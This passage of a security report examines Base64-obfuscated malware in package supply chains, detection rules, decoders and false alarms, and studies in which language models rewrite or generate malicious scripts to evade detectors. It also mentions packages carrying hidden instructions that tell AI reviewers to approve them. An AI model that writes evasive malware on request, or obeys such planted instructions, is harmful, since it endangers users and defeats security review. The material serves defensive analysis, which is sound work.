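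McMahon emailed PyPI at 11:58, published a warning on FutureSearch's blog at 12:02 and shared it on Reddit at 12:04. FutureSearch describes this as 72 minutes from first symptom to public disclosure, but that figure matches the time since the upload at 10:52, before LiteLLM had reached McMahon's laptop. The first symptom came when the processes began to multiply at about 11:00, a little over an hour before the disclosure.

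### Why coding agents use Base64 for ordinary commands

Claude's explanation was wrong about this string, but the practice it described is real. A coding agent often runs a short script by passing it through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell uses quotation marks to tell where a piece of text begins and ends. If an agent enters `python3 -c "print("hello")"`, the shell treats the second quotation mark as closing the first, and it removes all four marks. Python receives `print(hello)` and reports an error because nothing named `hello` exists.

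Longer scripts also contain dollar signs, backslashes and line breaks, which different shells treat differently. Base64 contains none of these characters, so an agent can encode the script and enter `python3 -c "from base64 import b64decode; exec(b64decode('cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik='))"` without escaping any of the script's characters. This command has the same form as LiteLLM's loader.

The only evidence that Claude Code does this routinely is Claude's own statement, and Anthropic does not appear to have documented the practice. The evidence for Codex is better. *Long Base64 Encoded Command via Scripting Interpreter*, a detection rule from the security company Elastic, flags commands of at least 4,000 characters that contain a long Base64 string and signs of decoding. Elastic rates such commands as high severity, but the rule exempts Python commands started by Codex that write decoded Base64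 to a file. The exemption does not cover passing the decoded text to `exec`.

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex CLI on Windows/WSL triggers EDR alert*, a user describes a security alert about an encoded command in PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language. The user decoded the command and found code for a desktop notification, whose title and message were themselves encoded in Base64. Codex had produced this nested encoding, which was harmless, but the user agreed that it looked enough like malware to justify the alert.

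### How often such alerts are false

No security team appears to have published a 2026 count of the alerts that agents set off with encoded commands. The closest figures, from Fishbein's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), cover alerts about AI tools in general. Fishbein reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from customers of the security company Intezer and found about 73,000 that involved AI. She classed 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as risky but not attacks, and 0.02%, about 15 alerts, as real attacks. The confirmed attacks she describes were phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait, and none came from a customer's own agent.

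One of the false alarms, "Encoded PowerShell Download and Run", came from Anthropic's genuine installer for the Claude desktop app. Intezer sells automatic alert sorting, so it has an interest in showing that most alerts waste time. Its figures also leave out attacks that raised no alert.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers one week of data from June 2026 and reports a similar problem. A rule more than five years old checks for PowerShell commands that attackers have disguised with string formatting. Agents write commands with similar formatting, so Sophos had to make the rule stricter. Another alert concerned a Claude Code add-on that used Base64 to pass browser data to a PowerShell command, which decrypted it. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule should have blocked it, as it did, because attackers steal passwords in the same way.

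An invented example shows why even a good check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose agents issue 10,000 encoded commands, one of which is malicious. A check catches 90% of malicious commands and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Harmless | 200 | 9,799 | 9,999 |
| All commands | 200.9 | 9,799.1 | 10,000 |

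Dividing 200.9 by 0.9 gives about 223, so about one alert in 223 is real. Catching every malicious command would improve this only to one in 201. Nearly all the alerts come from harmless commands, so cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.1% would help much more, improving it to about one in 12.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised agents on company computers, says a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. At five minutes each, the 200 false alarms in the example would take nearly 17 hours. The paper also says users will lose trust in a detector within a day if it interrupts them at every build.

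The example also helps explain Claude's mistake. Claude could reasonably start by assuming that an encoded command was harmless. The two decoded lines should have barely changed that assumption, since `import subprocess` and `import tempfile` are common in both harmless and malicious scripts. Harmless scripts almost never collect passwords and send them to an unknown address, so finding code that does this can outweigh starting odds of only one in 10,000 that a command is malicious. But getting that evidence requires decoding the whole string.

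Exempting trusted agents would remove many false alarms, but it would also exempt malware that arrives through them. Claude had found it reassuring that the processes came from tools such as uv, but uv had downloaded the malware. In July 2026, Elastic investigated a Mac on which Claude Code had exposed a local program to the internet, sent login details to it and set up the connection to survive a restart. Elastic could not tell whether this was a developer managing a private dashboard or something worse. It advises analysts not to close such alerts automatically just because Claude or Cursor started the process.

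### How closely people check AI-written code

Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

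The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. But an encoded command would probably be harder to catch than the clearly dangerous ones in the study, and some users would never see it because they have told Claude Code to run certain commands without asking. Nearly half of active command-line users had set such rules by June 2026, and many of the rules allow anything passed to Python.

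Review can also happen later, when someone submits a pull request, a proposed change to a project's shared code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub and found that 61.4% had no recorded review. Someone, especially a developer supervising the agent, may still have read the code without leaving a comment.

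A fairer comparison uses only projects with both AI and human pull requests. In those projects, 71% of the agents' requests had a recorded review, compared with 65% of the humans' requests. But humans alone reviewed 8% of the agents' reviewed requests, compared with 25% of the humans'. Including requests reviewed by both humans and AI tools raises these shares to 42% and 47%. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix an error, compared with under 2% of those on human-written code.

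Developers say they are more careful than these records suggest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If still unsure, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) offers some support from actual behavior, citing an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

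In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), only 48% of the 1,149 developers fully agreed that they always check AI-assisted code before committing it to a project, although 96% did not fully trust such code to work correctly. Sonar sells tools for checking code. It ran the survey in October 2025, so habits may have changed since.

Extra care doesn't necessarily help against encoded malware. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.2% of respondents said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, but a reviewer can't reason through a string they haven't decoded. Respondents also gave more priority to running AI-written code on their own machines, which would launch a hidden payload.

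### Rules for reviewing machine-written code

Reviewers should refuse executable code stored as an opaque string, even without proof that it is malicious. A reviewer who can't read code has no basis for approving it, however rare attacks are. A false alarm also takes much less work to resolve here than in a security team's queue, because the agent that wrote the string can usually replace it with readable code in seconds. Images, certificates and other ordinary data can stay in Base64.

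The next step is to ask for the plain source. An agent can save its script as a file and run it, which avoids the quoting problem and leaves something to review. Atloop, a framework for coding agents, has a separate tool for running Python without this problem. Its documentation lists as another benefit that error messages can show the script.

Launching a command in plain text instead of encoding it can also stop antivirus alerts. In a 2019 GitHub discussion reproduced by Lightrun, a user reported that antivirus software had stopped reacting to a code-editor extension once the extension launched its command unencoded. The antivirus company had suggested filtering out that type of alert, which would have left the user with less protection. A description of what the string does can't replace its source, since Claude's first description was fluent but wrong.

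If nobody can supply the source, the reviewer should decode the string without executing it, in an isolated environment with no passwords on it. The reviewer should continue until no encoded layer remains, because the first lines of a script may reveal nothing, as happened with McMahon's two lines. The safest way to inspect a Python package is to download the wheel and open it as an archive, because even downloading a source archive with pip can run `setup.py`.

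Reviewers should check what an agent or editor installed as well as what it wrote. No AI assistant had written LiteLLM's payload or proposed it in a pull request on McMahon's laptop, so reading every line his agents wrote would not have found it. Checking only his project's package list would have missed it too. The project was safe because it used LiteLLM 1.70.4 and allowed only versions below 1.77.3, but the malware came in through a tool that Cursor started. After the public warning, McMahon reopened Cursor and triggered the malicious package a second time.

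A practical review would list the packages added or updated during the agent's work, including indirect dependencies, and then look for files that run automatically, such as .pth files and installation scripts. Few teams can read every package in full, so such a review works best together with the waiting period and lock files that PyPI recommends.

Some projects can't follow the first rule as it stands because their builds need embedded code. For example, `get-pip.py`, the usual script for installing pip on a computer that lacks it, contains a full copy of pip as encoded text because it can't rely on a package installer to fetch it. A reviewer who keeps making exceptions for such strings may also stop looking at them.

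These projects can still keep the readable source and let the build create the string. People review the source, and an automatic check decodes the string and compares the result with the source to confirm that nobody has put anything else in the package. Comparing the decoded contents works better than comparing the strings, because different versions of a compression tool can produce different strings from the same files. If a supplier provides only the encoded form, reviewers have to treat it like any other program without source code and decide whether to trust the supplier.

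Google Cloud's *Command and Control* says that decoding Base64 and passing it straight to an interpreter is a strong sign of malicious activity outside workloads where it is expected, such as build pipelines. Allowing for expected workloads is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, but the malicious version of Trivy collected credentials in build pipelines. An exception should therefore name the particular string or build step that needs it, rather than exempt build systems altogether.

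## Eight npm packages with seventy layers, and the rules and decoders used on them

Two or three decoding steps revealed every script hidden in LiteLLM's March releases. *8 Malicious npm Packages Deliver Multi-Layered Chrome Browser Information Stealer* (2025), by the software security company JFrog, describes eight npm packages with a payload under about seventy layers. Most of the layers worked the same way, so JFrog's researchers used a custom script to help them reach the payload.

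### What the layers contained

The packages had names such as `react-sxt` and `react-native-control`, so they looked like add-ons for React, a common JavaScript library for building user interfaces. They targeted Google Chrome users on Windows, and all eight carried the same payload.

Each package started with JavaScript obfuscated in the style of a public tool, obfuscator.io. This hid a setup script that stopped any running Python programs and installed Python if the computer didn't have it. It then saved an obfuscated Python script in a temporary file and tried up to six ways of starting it until one worked.

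The Python script defined a short function that reversed a string, decoded it from Base64 and decompressed the result with zlib. `exec` then ran the output, which passed another string to the same function. The reversal is a minor obstacle. It turns the harmless string `cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik=` into `=kiIvxGblhmIoQnbpJHc`, which an ordinary decoder can't read, but the equals sign at the front shows that the string is backwards. One of the strings JFrog published starts with two equals signs.

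After 64 rounds of this, JFrog's script reached a layer of compiled Python, which is instructions for the interpreter instead of readable text. The attackers had reversed these instructions and compressed them twice with another method, bz2. The researchers had to decompile the result, which means reconstructing its source code. Compiled Python often works only with the Python version that produced it, which is probably why the setup script installed a specific version.

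| Number of layers, from the outside in | Steps in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | JavaScript obfuscation |
| 65 | Reversed text, Base64, zlib |
| 1 | Compiled Python, reversed bytes, bz2 twice |
| 1 | Compiled Python, reversed bytes, bz2 once |
| 2 | The previous two layers again |

JFrog's total of seventy layers adds up only if the 64 rounds were wrapped in one more round of the same kind, so the table lists 65. JFrog counts each round of Base64 and zlib as one layer. Counting the two separately would give more than 130 layers.

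The innermost layer was a program that stole passwords, credit card details and cookies from Chrome, along with data from four cryptocurrency wallets that run as browser extensions. It uploaded everything to servers at the hosting company Railway. A backup destination on the chat service Discord still had the placeholder `your-webhook-token` in its address. JFrog doesn't say who or what wrote the program, and the placeholder isn't enough to tell, because such leftovers are common in both copied templates and AI-generated code.

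### Ready-made layers and earlier cases

The attackers probably didn't design the mechanism, which JFrog calls highly sophisticated. *Discount Programming Devices*, a solution to a 2024 training puzzle, shows the same decoding function. The puzzle's author claims they obfuscated the script with "a tool on the internet". With such a tool, seventy layers take an attacker little more effort than one. Another solution, *Discount Programming Devices (Huntress CTF 2024)* (2024), describes removing `exec`, printing the result and doing the same with the next layer.

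The same three steps hid a payload in aiocpa, a Python package for cryptocurrency payments. PyPI's *Malware Package Analysis* (2024) reports that the package's own maintainer added the payload in November 2024, wrapped in fifty layers. secure.software, a site that analyses packages, counts 12,815 downloads of aiocpa across all its versions. The obfuscation alone broke PyPI's rules, but the analyst wanted to be sure before removing the project because it wasn't new. The analyst wrote a function to undo the layers and found nine lines of code that sent users' access tokens to a Telegram bot.

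The layers kept people from reading those nine lines, but they also made the file easier to notice. ReversingLabs, the security company that reported aiocpa, says its researchers often see repeated Base64 and zlib in malicious packages. Its tools look for very long strings in files that also decode Base64 and run code.

An earlier case involved two PyPI packages, Pyward and pywarder. Checkmarx's *A Deep Dive into 70 Layers of Obfuscated Info-Stealer Malware* describes them but never explains what the seventy layers did. Under the layers, the researchers found only code that downloaded a second script, which had its own layers. The second script turned off Windows Defender, blocked antivirus websites, took screenshots and webcam pictures, and copied files with words such as "password" or "tax" in their names. It also contained references to Hexa-Grabber, a project once available on GitHub,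 so at least part of it was probably public code.

The packages JFrog reported contained the whole payload, so anyone with a copy could decode it later. With Pyward and pywarder, an analyst also needed the second script, which the attackers could change or delete at any time.

### Why seventy layers need compression

Each layer of Base64 makes a text about 4/3 as long, so n layers multiply its length by (4/3)ⁿ. Without compression, a script of 1 kB would grow as follows:

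| Layers of Base64 | Growth factor | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 kB |
| 10 | 18 | 18 kB |
| 29 | 4,200 | 4.2 MB |
| 50 | 1.77 million | 1.77 GB |
| 64 | 99 million | 99 GB |
| 70 | 557 million | 557 GB |

Even aiocpa's payload, at about 350 characters, would have grown to roughly 600 MB after fifty layers.

Compression prevents this because each Base64 character takes up eight bits in a file but carries only six bits of information. Zlib gives common characters short codes and rare ones longer codes. When 64 characters are about equally common, each gets a code of about six bits, so the text shrinks to about three quarters of its size. The next layer of Base64 makes the compressed data 4/3 as long, which returns it to about its original size.

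*Obfuscated Compressibility* compared three compression methods on Base64 text and found that only gzip, which uses the same algorithm as zlib, could undo the growth from Base64. Lemire (2017) likewise reports that ordinary compression can make Base64's extra size negligible on web pages. In JFrog's packages, each round also added a 14-character call to the decoding function and some zlib overhead, so the file still grew, but slowly.

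### Searching for encoded words with YARA

Malware researchers use YARA to search files for patterns. A YARA rule lists strings or byte patterns and the conditions under which a file matches. With the `base64` option, a rule can search for a word inside base64-encoded text without decoding it.

*Searching for Content in Base-64 Strings* (2017) explains the method. Because a word's encoding depends on where it starts in a group of three bytes, there are only three forms to search for. The characters at the edges of the encoded word may also depend on the neighbouring text, so the search leaves them out. The word `print` has these three forms:

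| Where `print` starts in its group | Text to search for |
|---|---|
| First byte | `cHJpbn` |
| Second byte | `ByaW50` |
| Third byte | `wcmlud` |

The first form appears in `cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik=`, and the second in `CnByaW50KCJoZWxsbyIp`, which encodes the same command with a line break in front. According to the source code of YARA-X, a newer version of YARA, the Base64 encoding of any text that contains the word must contain one of the three forms.

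Leaving out the edges can cause false matches. According to YARA's documentation, a search for "This program cannot", a phrase found in most Windows programs, also matches "Dhis program cannow". This hardly matters for a long phrase, but the documentation advises against using the option on single characters. VirusTotal's *Text patterns* says YARA-X has fixed the problem, but the fix means it rejects patterns shorter than three characters. In both versions, the option can't be combined with the one that ignores case, so a rule needs a separate entry for each capitalization.

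A second layer of Base64 gives each of the three forms three possible positions, for nine forms in total. Under n layers, a word can have up to 3ⁿ forms, or 59,049 for ten layers. Perishable Press encodes `eval(base64_decode(` one to four times, which gives four strings to search for. If every position is counted, the string can have up to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 forms across those four depths.

Searching for encoded words doesn't work on compressed text, because the compressed form of a word depends on the text around it. Each string in JFrog's 65 similar layers decodes from Base64 to compressed data, so this search would find nothing there.

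Rules for one or two particular layers are more practical. Windows programs start with the letters MZ, which become TV after one layer of Base64 and VF after two, so a rule can look for a known opening. MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware samples, records 342 sightings for a rule that detects programs encoded twice, the latest in January 2026. A rule for programs hidden in reversed Base64 had 525 sightings there by April 2026.

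A rule can also detect a combination of encodings. Nextron Systems examined a Base64-encoded script that contained a list of hexadecimal numbers. The list's regular pattern was still recognisable in the Base64 text, and the company wrote a YARA rule to match that pattern.

### The opening that gives away repeated encoding

Encoding a text in Base64 over and over makes its opening converge on the same characters, whatever the text was. These are the first eight characters of `print("hello")` after different numbers of layers:

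| Layers of Base64 | First eight characters |
|---|---|
| 1 | `cHJpbnQo` |
| 2 | `Y0hKcGJu` |
| 3 | `WTBoS2NH` |
| 4 | `V1RCb1My` |
| 6 | `VmpGU1Ey` |
| 8 | `Vm0xd1Ix` |
| 10 | `Vm0wd2VH` |
| 11 | `Vm0wd2Qy` |

From the eleventh layer on, the encoded text always starts with the same eight characters, `Vm0wd2Qy`. A puzzle solution on CTFtime, a site about hacking competitions, shows this by encoding those eight characters, which gives a longer text that starts with them too.

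The first character of a Base64 text depends only on the first six bits of the input. If the input starts with V, those bits are 010101, or 21, which Base64 encodes as V. *Examining the fixed point in base64* shows that any other starting character also leads to V within a few rounds of encoding. The second character then settles on m, and the later characters settle after it. Every three settled characters determine four in the next round, so the settled part keeps growing.

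A programmer known as p4bl0 encoded "HN", "Hello Hacker News" and "Bonjour Hacker News" twenty times each, and all three results started with the same 76 characters.

A scanner can therefore search for the single string `Vm0wd2Qy`, whatever the payload. A random Base64 string has about one chance in 281 trillion of starting with it, so a match almost certainly means that someone encoded a text about ten times or more, though the text may not be malicious.

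The search works only when the same text is encoded repeatedly. In a script within a script, each layer also encodes a loader. If the loader starts with `exec(b`, the encoded text starts with `ZXhlYyhi` at any depth and never converges to the prefix that repeated encoding produces. Compression also breaks the pattern, because each round then encodes compressed bytes, not Base64 characters. Zlib's usual header becomes `eJ` in Base64, and reversing the string, as the packages JFrog described did, moves it to the end as `Je`.

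### How a recursive decoder works

A recursive decoder applies the same procedure to its own results. This removes the need to predict what a word will look like under several layers. The general algorithm is:

1. Find candidates, such as long runs of Base64 characters or data that starts with a known compression header.
2. Try every decoder that fits a candidate, without running the output.
3. Score the results by how much they look like text, code or a known file type, and drop those that look like noise.
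4. Go back to step 1 with each remaining result.
5. Stop when there are no candidates left or the decoder reaches a limit on depth, output size or time.

CyberChef, a free browser-based tool created by the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has a function called "Magic" that works this way. Magic compares the input with patterns for common encodings, including versions of Base64 that use other alphabets, and tries the decoder for each match. It then checks whether the output starts like a known file type, whether it is valid text and how high its entropy is.

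Magic also compares the output with Wikipedia text in 38 languages, or 245 in the extended setting. It uses Pearson's chi-squared test, χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E, where O is the number of times a byte value occurs in the output and E is the number expected in that language. A low total means a close match. This test probably helps less with scripts than with messages, because code contains many more brackets and symbols than Wikipedia text does.

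The harmless command with three layers of Base64, `WTBoS2NHSnVVVzlKYldoc1lrZDRka2xwYXowPQ==`, shows how the loop runs. All 40 characters are valid in Base64, and 40 is a multiple of four, so the string matches the pattern. Decoding it gives `Y0hKcGJuUW9JbWhsYkd4dklpaz0=`, which is valid text and also matches the pattern. The second round gives `cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik=`, and the third gives `print("hello")`. The loop stops there because Base64 doesn't use brackets or quotation marks, so the pattern no longer matches.

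### Why depth gives little protection

Each extra layer adds only one round to a decoding loop. Under 29 layers of plain Base64, a keyword search might have to check up to 69 trillion forms of a single word, but a loop would need 29 rounds. Each round also shortens the string to three quarters of its length, so the next round has less to decode. The sum 1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + … never exceeds 4, so the loop processes less than four times the length of the encoded string it starts with, however many layers there are.

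*cyberchef recipes*, a collection of instructions for the tool, includes two real examples. The first uses six steps to undo 29 rounds of Base64 and compression. The steps find the longest runs of Base64 characters, decode and decompress them, and jump back to the start. The second uses five similar steps to undo 21 rounds in a PHP script that gives an attacker control of a web server. Another recipe decodes a script before running a YARA rule on the output, so the rule can search for ordinary words.

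Layers that use different methods are harder to decode than many layers that use the same one. JFrog's script handled the identical rounds, but the compiled layers beneath them needed other methods. Xygeni's *Dissecting a Multi-Stage Infostealer Malware Package* describes a harder case, the PyPI package threadfluent, which encrypted its payload with three methods in turn. As with the package ethereim, the keys came with the encrypted text, but a decoder first has to identify the right methods and keys from the loader.

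In other layers of threadfluent, the attackers split the encoded text among more than a hundred variables, so a tool that decodes each string separately wouldn't recover the script. A decoder would have to work on the program's structure, as CASHEWS does, to find how the pieces fit together.

A decoder's settings can also stop it before it has removed every layer. rxchef's *Magic*, which documents a version of the function written in the programming language Rust, gives a default depth of three. That is just enough for the triple-encoded command above, but a user would have to raise the limit for a package like JFrog's.

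### Wrong guesses and expanding files

Base64 has no built-in error check, so almost any string with the right characters and length decodes to something. The word `function`, which appears in most JavaScript programs, matches CyberChef's Base64 pattern if it is the whole input. It decodes to the bytes 126, 233, 220, 182, 42 and 39, which aren't valid text, so scoring would rank Base64 low as a guess for this input.

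A minimum length prevents many wrong guesses about which text is Base64. Several instructions in *cyberchef recipes* match only runs of at least 30 Base64 characters, which would exclude the word `function` but also miss the 20-character Base64 encoding of `print("hello")`.

A decoder that scores its guesses can also reject a correct one. Decoding the Base64 in one of JFrog's 65 similar layers produces compressed data, which has high entropy and looks like noise. CyberChef ranks results with lower entropy higher, so it needs other evidence, such as a compression header, to identify the correct result. The compressed data in the PHP example has no header, which may be why its recipe specifies the decompression method instead of leaving Magic to guess it.

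SANS ISC, a security research site, shows that when a Base64 string is missing its first character, the decoded data is shifted by six bits and makes no sense. An analyst who suspects this can shift the data back, and a decoder could try the same correction on every failed result.

But extra guesses multiply quickly. CyberChef's intensive mode tries 255 versions of the data under single-byte XOR, a simple cipher, and another seven with the bits rotated. A decoder that tried all 262 variations on every result for three levels would have to score about 18 million results at the third level alone. A loop for known layers avoids this because it tries only the steps the analyst has chosen.

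A zlib-compressed file can also expand to about 1,030 times its size if the original data is highly repetitive, according to zlib's technical notes. At that ratio, a 10 MB file would become about 10 GB. Compressing the file again would probably make it even smaller, so the total expansion from decoding both layers could be even greater.

A decoder should track the size of its output during decompression and stop at a fixed limit. If it checks the size only afterward, it may run out of memory first. The limit should apply to the combined output of all branches, because thousands of small results can use as much memory as one large file.

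If a decoder reaches a limit, it should report the file as undecoded and pass it to a person, since the remaining layers could contain anything.

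## Malicious code written or rewritten by language models

A decoding loop helps only if the malicious code is encoded. Instead of encoding it, an attacker can use a language model to rewrite the code so that it does the same thing but reads like part of an ordinary program.

### Encoding compared with plausible rewriting

Encoding turns the harmless command from the first section, `print("hello")`, into `exec(b64decode("cHJpbnQoImhlbGxvIik="))`, which is a loader and an unreadable string. A language model might instead rewrite the command as a function called `show_status` that takes the word "hello" from a list of messages, checks that it isn't empty and prints it. This version has no loader or encoded string, so a scanner that measures entropy or looks for `exec` finds nothing unusual.

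But the rewritten code's instructions are all readable. The word `print` is still in the file, and in real malware the calls that read saved passwords and open network connections are still there too. A keyword search can find these calls, and taint tracking may be able to follow a password from one to the other. A reader can also work out what the program does without decoding anything, but then has to judge whether it should be doing that, since backup programs also read private files and send them elsewhere.

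| | Encoded code | Plausibly rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| Visible signs | A loader and usually a long string | Often none |
| Keyword search | Finds only the loader | Finds the same function names as in harmless programs |
| Entropy | Often high | Normal |
| Decoding loop | Recovers the code if it knows the methods | Has nothing to decode |
| Reviewer's main task | Decode the string | Judge what the code is for |

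### Rewritten JavaScript and a retrained detector

Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* describes an early rewriting experiment from around the end of 2024. The researchers took a few hundred real samples of malicious JavaScript and had a language model rewrite each in small steps. After each step, their program scored the results with the company's own detector and kept the version that looked least malicious. It also simulated running each version and discarded any that behaved differently from the original. By the end, the detector's verdict had changed from malicious to harmless for 88% of the samples.

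The researchers also uploaded one rewritten phishing script to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many companies' scanners. Thirteen scanners had flagged the original script, but none flagged the rewritten version, even four days later. These scanners had played no part in the rewriting, so the changes worked against more than the detector they were designed to evade. Unit 42 says VirusTotal detections also fell significantly for its other samples but gives no average. The 88% figure also applies to an attacker who can query the detector as often as they like.

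The rewritten code looked more natural than the output of obfuscator.io, the tool whose style JFrog recognised in the eight npm packages. When the researchers applied both methods to the same kind of scripts, the entropy of the model's versions was much closer to that of the originals. An entropy limit strict enough to catch the tool's output could therefore miss the model's versions.

To improve its detector, Unit 42 then had the model produce 10,000 variants of phishing scripts from 2021 or earlier and added them to the training data. After retraining, the detection rate on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later rose by 10%. The company doesn't give the starting rate, so the size of the gain is unclear. If the detector had caught 80% before, a 10% rise could mean either 88% or 90%. The company also gives no figure for false positives, which retraining could have increased.

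The later scripts were real malware, not newly rewritten samples. The result suggests that rewritten code is useful training data, but it doesn't show how well the retrained detector would work if an attacker started rewriting code to evade it.

### Seven versions of one script

At the time, Unit 42 thought models were much better at rewriting malware than at creating it. By 2026, models could do both. In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (2026), Roedig, Murphy and colleagues at University College Cork asked Cursor, the code editor from the LiteLLM case, for a short script that compresses a folder and uploads it to a web server. The server ran on the same computer, so no data left the machine. Cursor then wrote six more versions that did the same job. The researchers let Cursor choose the model, so the results can't be attributed to a particular model.

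The only static detector in the study was a small program, also written by Cursor, that checked scripts against a file of YARA rules. It caught the first script. Cursor then alternated between writing a new version to evade the rules and updating the rules to catch it. All six new versions evaded the existing rules, and each update caught the version it targeted.

Detection therefore fell from one out of one to none out of six, but Cursor had been told to pass the check. The rules were also narrow. The first matched the folder's name together with a particular upload command, and the researchers acknowledge that a person would probably have written a more general rule. They didn't test any commercial antivirus product. They cite an earlier study in which VirusTotal's scanners missed malware that a model had written in small pieces. The same scanners consistently caught malware from a model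 that researchers had retrained to ignore its safety rules.

Cursor varied the program that sent the data and, in most versions, disguised some of the text. One version used Base64 and another hexadecimal, but none put one encoding inside another. In the last version, the hexadecimal hides only the folder's location, and most of the script is easy to read. Decoding the Base64 version would presumably have revealed the folder's name, but the rules still wouldn't have matched because they also required an upload command that this version didn't use.

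When the researchers ran the seven scripts, a standard Linux tracing tool recorded the same three events each time. The script started a compression program, which opened the folder, and a connection to the server followed. Falco, a security tool that monitors running programs, flagged the folder access and the connection in every version.

This is good evidence that a script's text can change without changing what the script does. It is weaker evidence that monitoring would catch such scripts in practice, because the Falco rules contained the exact folder and server address. They were about as specific as the YARA rules, and an attacker could avoid the address rule by using a new address. Falco also checks each event separately, so a rule can't detect that a script read the folder and then connected to a server. Another program has to connect the two events.

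*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) found a similar pattern in another scripting language. Programs that models wrote to match real malware often had quite different text but still behaved as intended.

### Why one signature caught a hundred programs

The Cork researchers conclude that AI makes static detection increasingly unreliable, but Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about signatures in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly write a four-part program that finds files, encrypts them and sends them away. Other AI agents or an ordinary script checked that the parts worked. The researchers generated 100 programs without asking for variety, and another 100 by showing the model its earlier designs and telling it to do something different.

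A working program cost $0.41 on average in the first group and $0.73 in the second, or about $730 for a thousand varied programs. Any two encryption parts in the second group differed in at least a quarter of their structure. For three of the four parts, a standard method for grouping similar programs left 88 to 93% of the samples ungrouped. Analysts who use such methods to recognise a malware family would have had little evidence that the samples were related.

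Yet a single signature could identify all 100 varied programs. The four parts had to work together, so they kept the same file names and the same function for sending data, however much the code inside them changed. Hortea and colleagues describe the variation as "wide but shallow" and argue that traditional signatures are still useful.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from the instructions. In the Cork study, the model had to get past the rules and could check each script against them. Claude had to avoid repeating its earlier designs, but it was not shown a signature to avoid. The researchers also prescribed the structure that made the programs detectable, and they had all 100 programs available when they looked for signatures. An attacker who asked for a single file with no fixed names would remove much of what the signature matched. So signatures can work against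 model-written malware, but probably not for long once the attacker knows them.

Of the 100 varied programs in the experiment, 92 used Base64 in the part that sends data. They used it to send the stolen files as text, and the code itself remained readable. At most three programs combined an encoding with a simple cipher. This suggests that asking a model for variety doesn't lead to nested layers. The experiment didn't test whether the model could produce them, because nobody asked it to hide the code from a reviewer.

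### What Amazon reports about malicious packages

Laboratory studies test what models can do, while Amazon can observe what attackers use them for because it scans packages from public registries. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, a post last updated in August 2026, says many malicious packages used to be recognizable because they "looked wrong": they had broken English and little documentation, or reused a function from earlier malware. According to AWS, generative AI removes many of these signs. Attackers can surround a backdoor with thousands of lines of well-written code, a believable project history and invented maintainers.

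The company also expects more packages to contain hidden instructions for AI reviewers to approve them. Coding assistants also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for a person or a coding agent to install the package.

AWS separately reports that many attackers have moved from hiding payloads in a single layer of Base64 to using several stages with real encryption. They keep the key outside the package, so decoding the file isn't enough. Some divide the work among several packages. One holds encrypted data that looks like a configuration file, another holds the code to decrypt it, and a third downloads and runs the payload. A scanner that looks for a loader and a long string in the same package would miss payloads split this way.

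AWS doesn't claim in the post that AI caused the move to encryption. It also gives no figures for how many packages contain AI-written code or how many use each method, so the post is useful as a description of what its analysts see, but not as evidence of how common any of it is. AWS sells Amazon Inspector and has a commercial interest in describing attacks that simpler tools miss.

In one of AWS's examples, a group linked to North Korea added a malicious file to the npm package typo-crypto in March 2025 and disguised it with layers of Base64 and a simple cipher. AWS doesn't suggest that a language model wrote the file.

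### How investigators attribute code to a model

Investigators usually rely on style to recognize code written by a language model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Python script that criminals planned to use against a previously unknown weakness in an administration tool. The script was full of explanatory comments, had a neat textbook layout and included an invented severity score for the weakness. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find and exploit the weakness, but doesn't think it was Google's own model, Gemini.

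The same report covers two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain decoy code, which does nothing useful but makes the program look harmless. In CANFAIL, comments label the unused blocks of code. Google thinks the attackers asked a model for filler and left its explanations in. LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time.

Comments that explain the decoy are fairly convincing evidence that a model wrote the code, since an attacker has no reason to write them by hand. The other signs are weaker, because human programmers also write long comments and repeat themselves, and many now learn from model-written examples. Attackers can also easily remove the signs. Roedig and colleagues deliberately left the comments and descriptive names in their scripts, and they note that one more instruction to Cursor would have disguised them. The guess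 that AI wrote part of the LiteLLM malware rested on a careless bug, which is even weaker evidence.

Software can detect subtler patterns. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 programs from 20 models and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each one. The best accuracy was 95.8% for five closely related OpenAI models and 88.5% for all twenty, compared with 20% and 5% for guessing. Accuracy for the five models was still about 90% after a tool shortened the names of variables and functions, so the classifier must have relied partly on how the code was organised.

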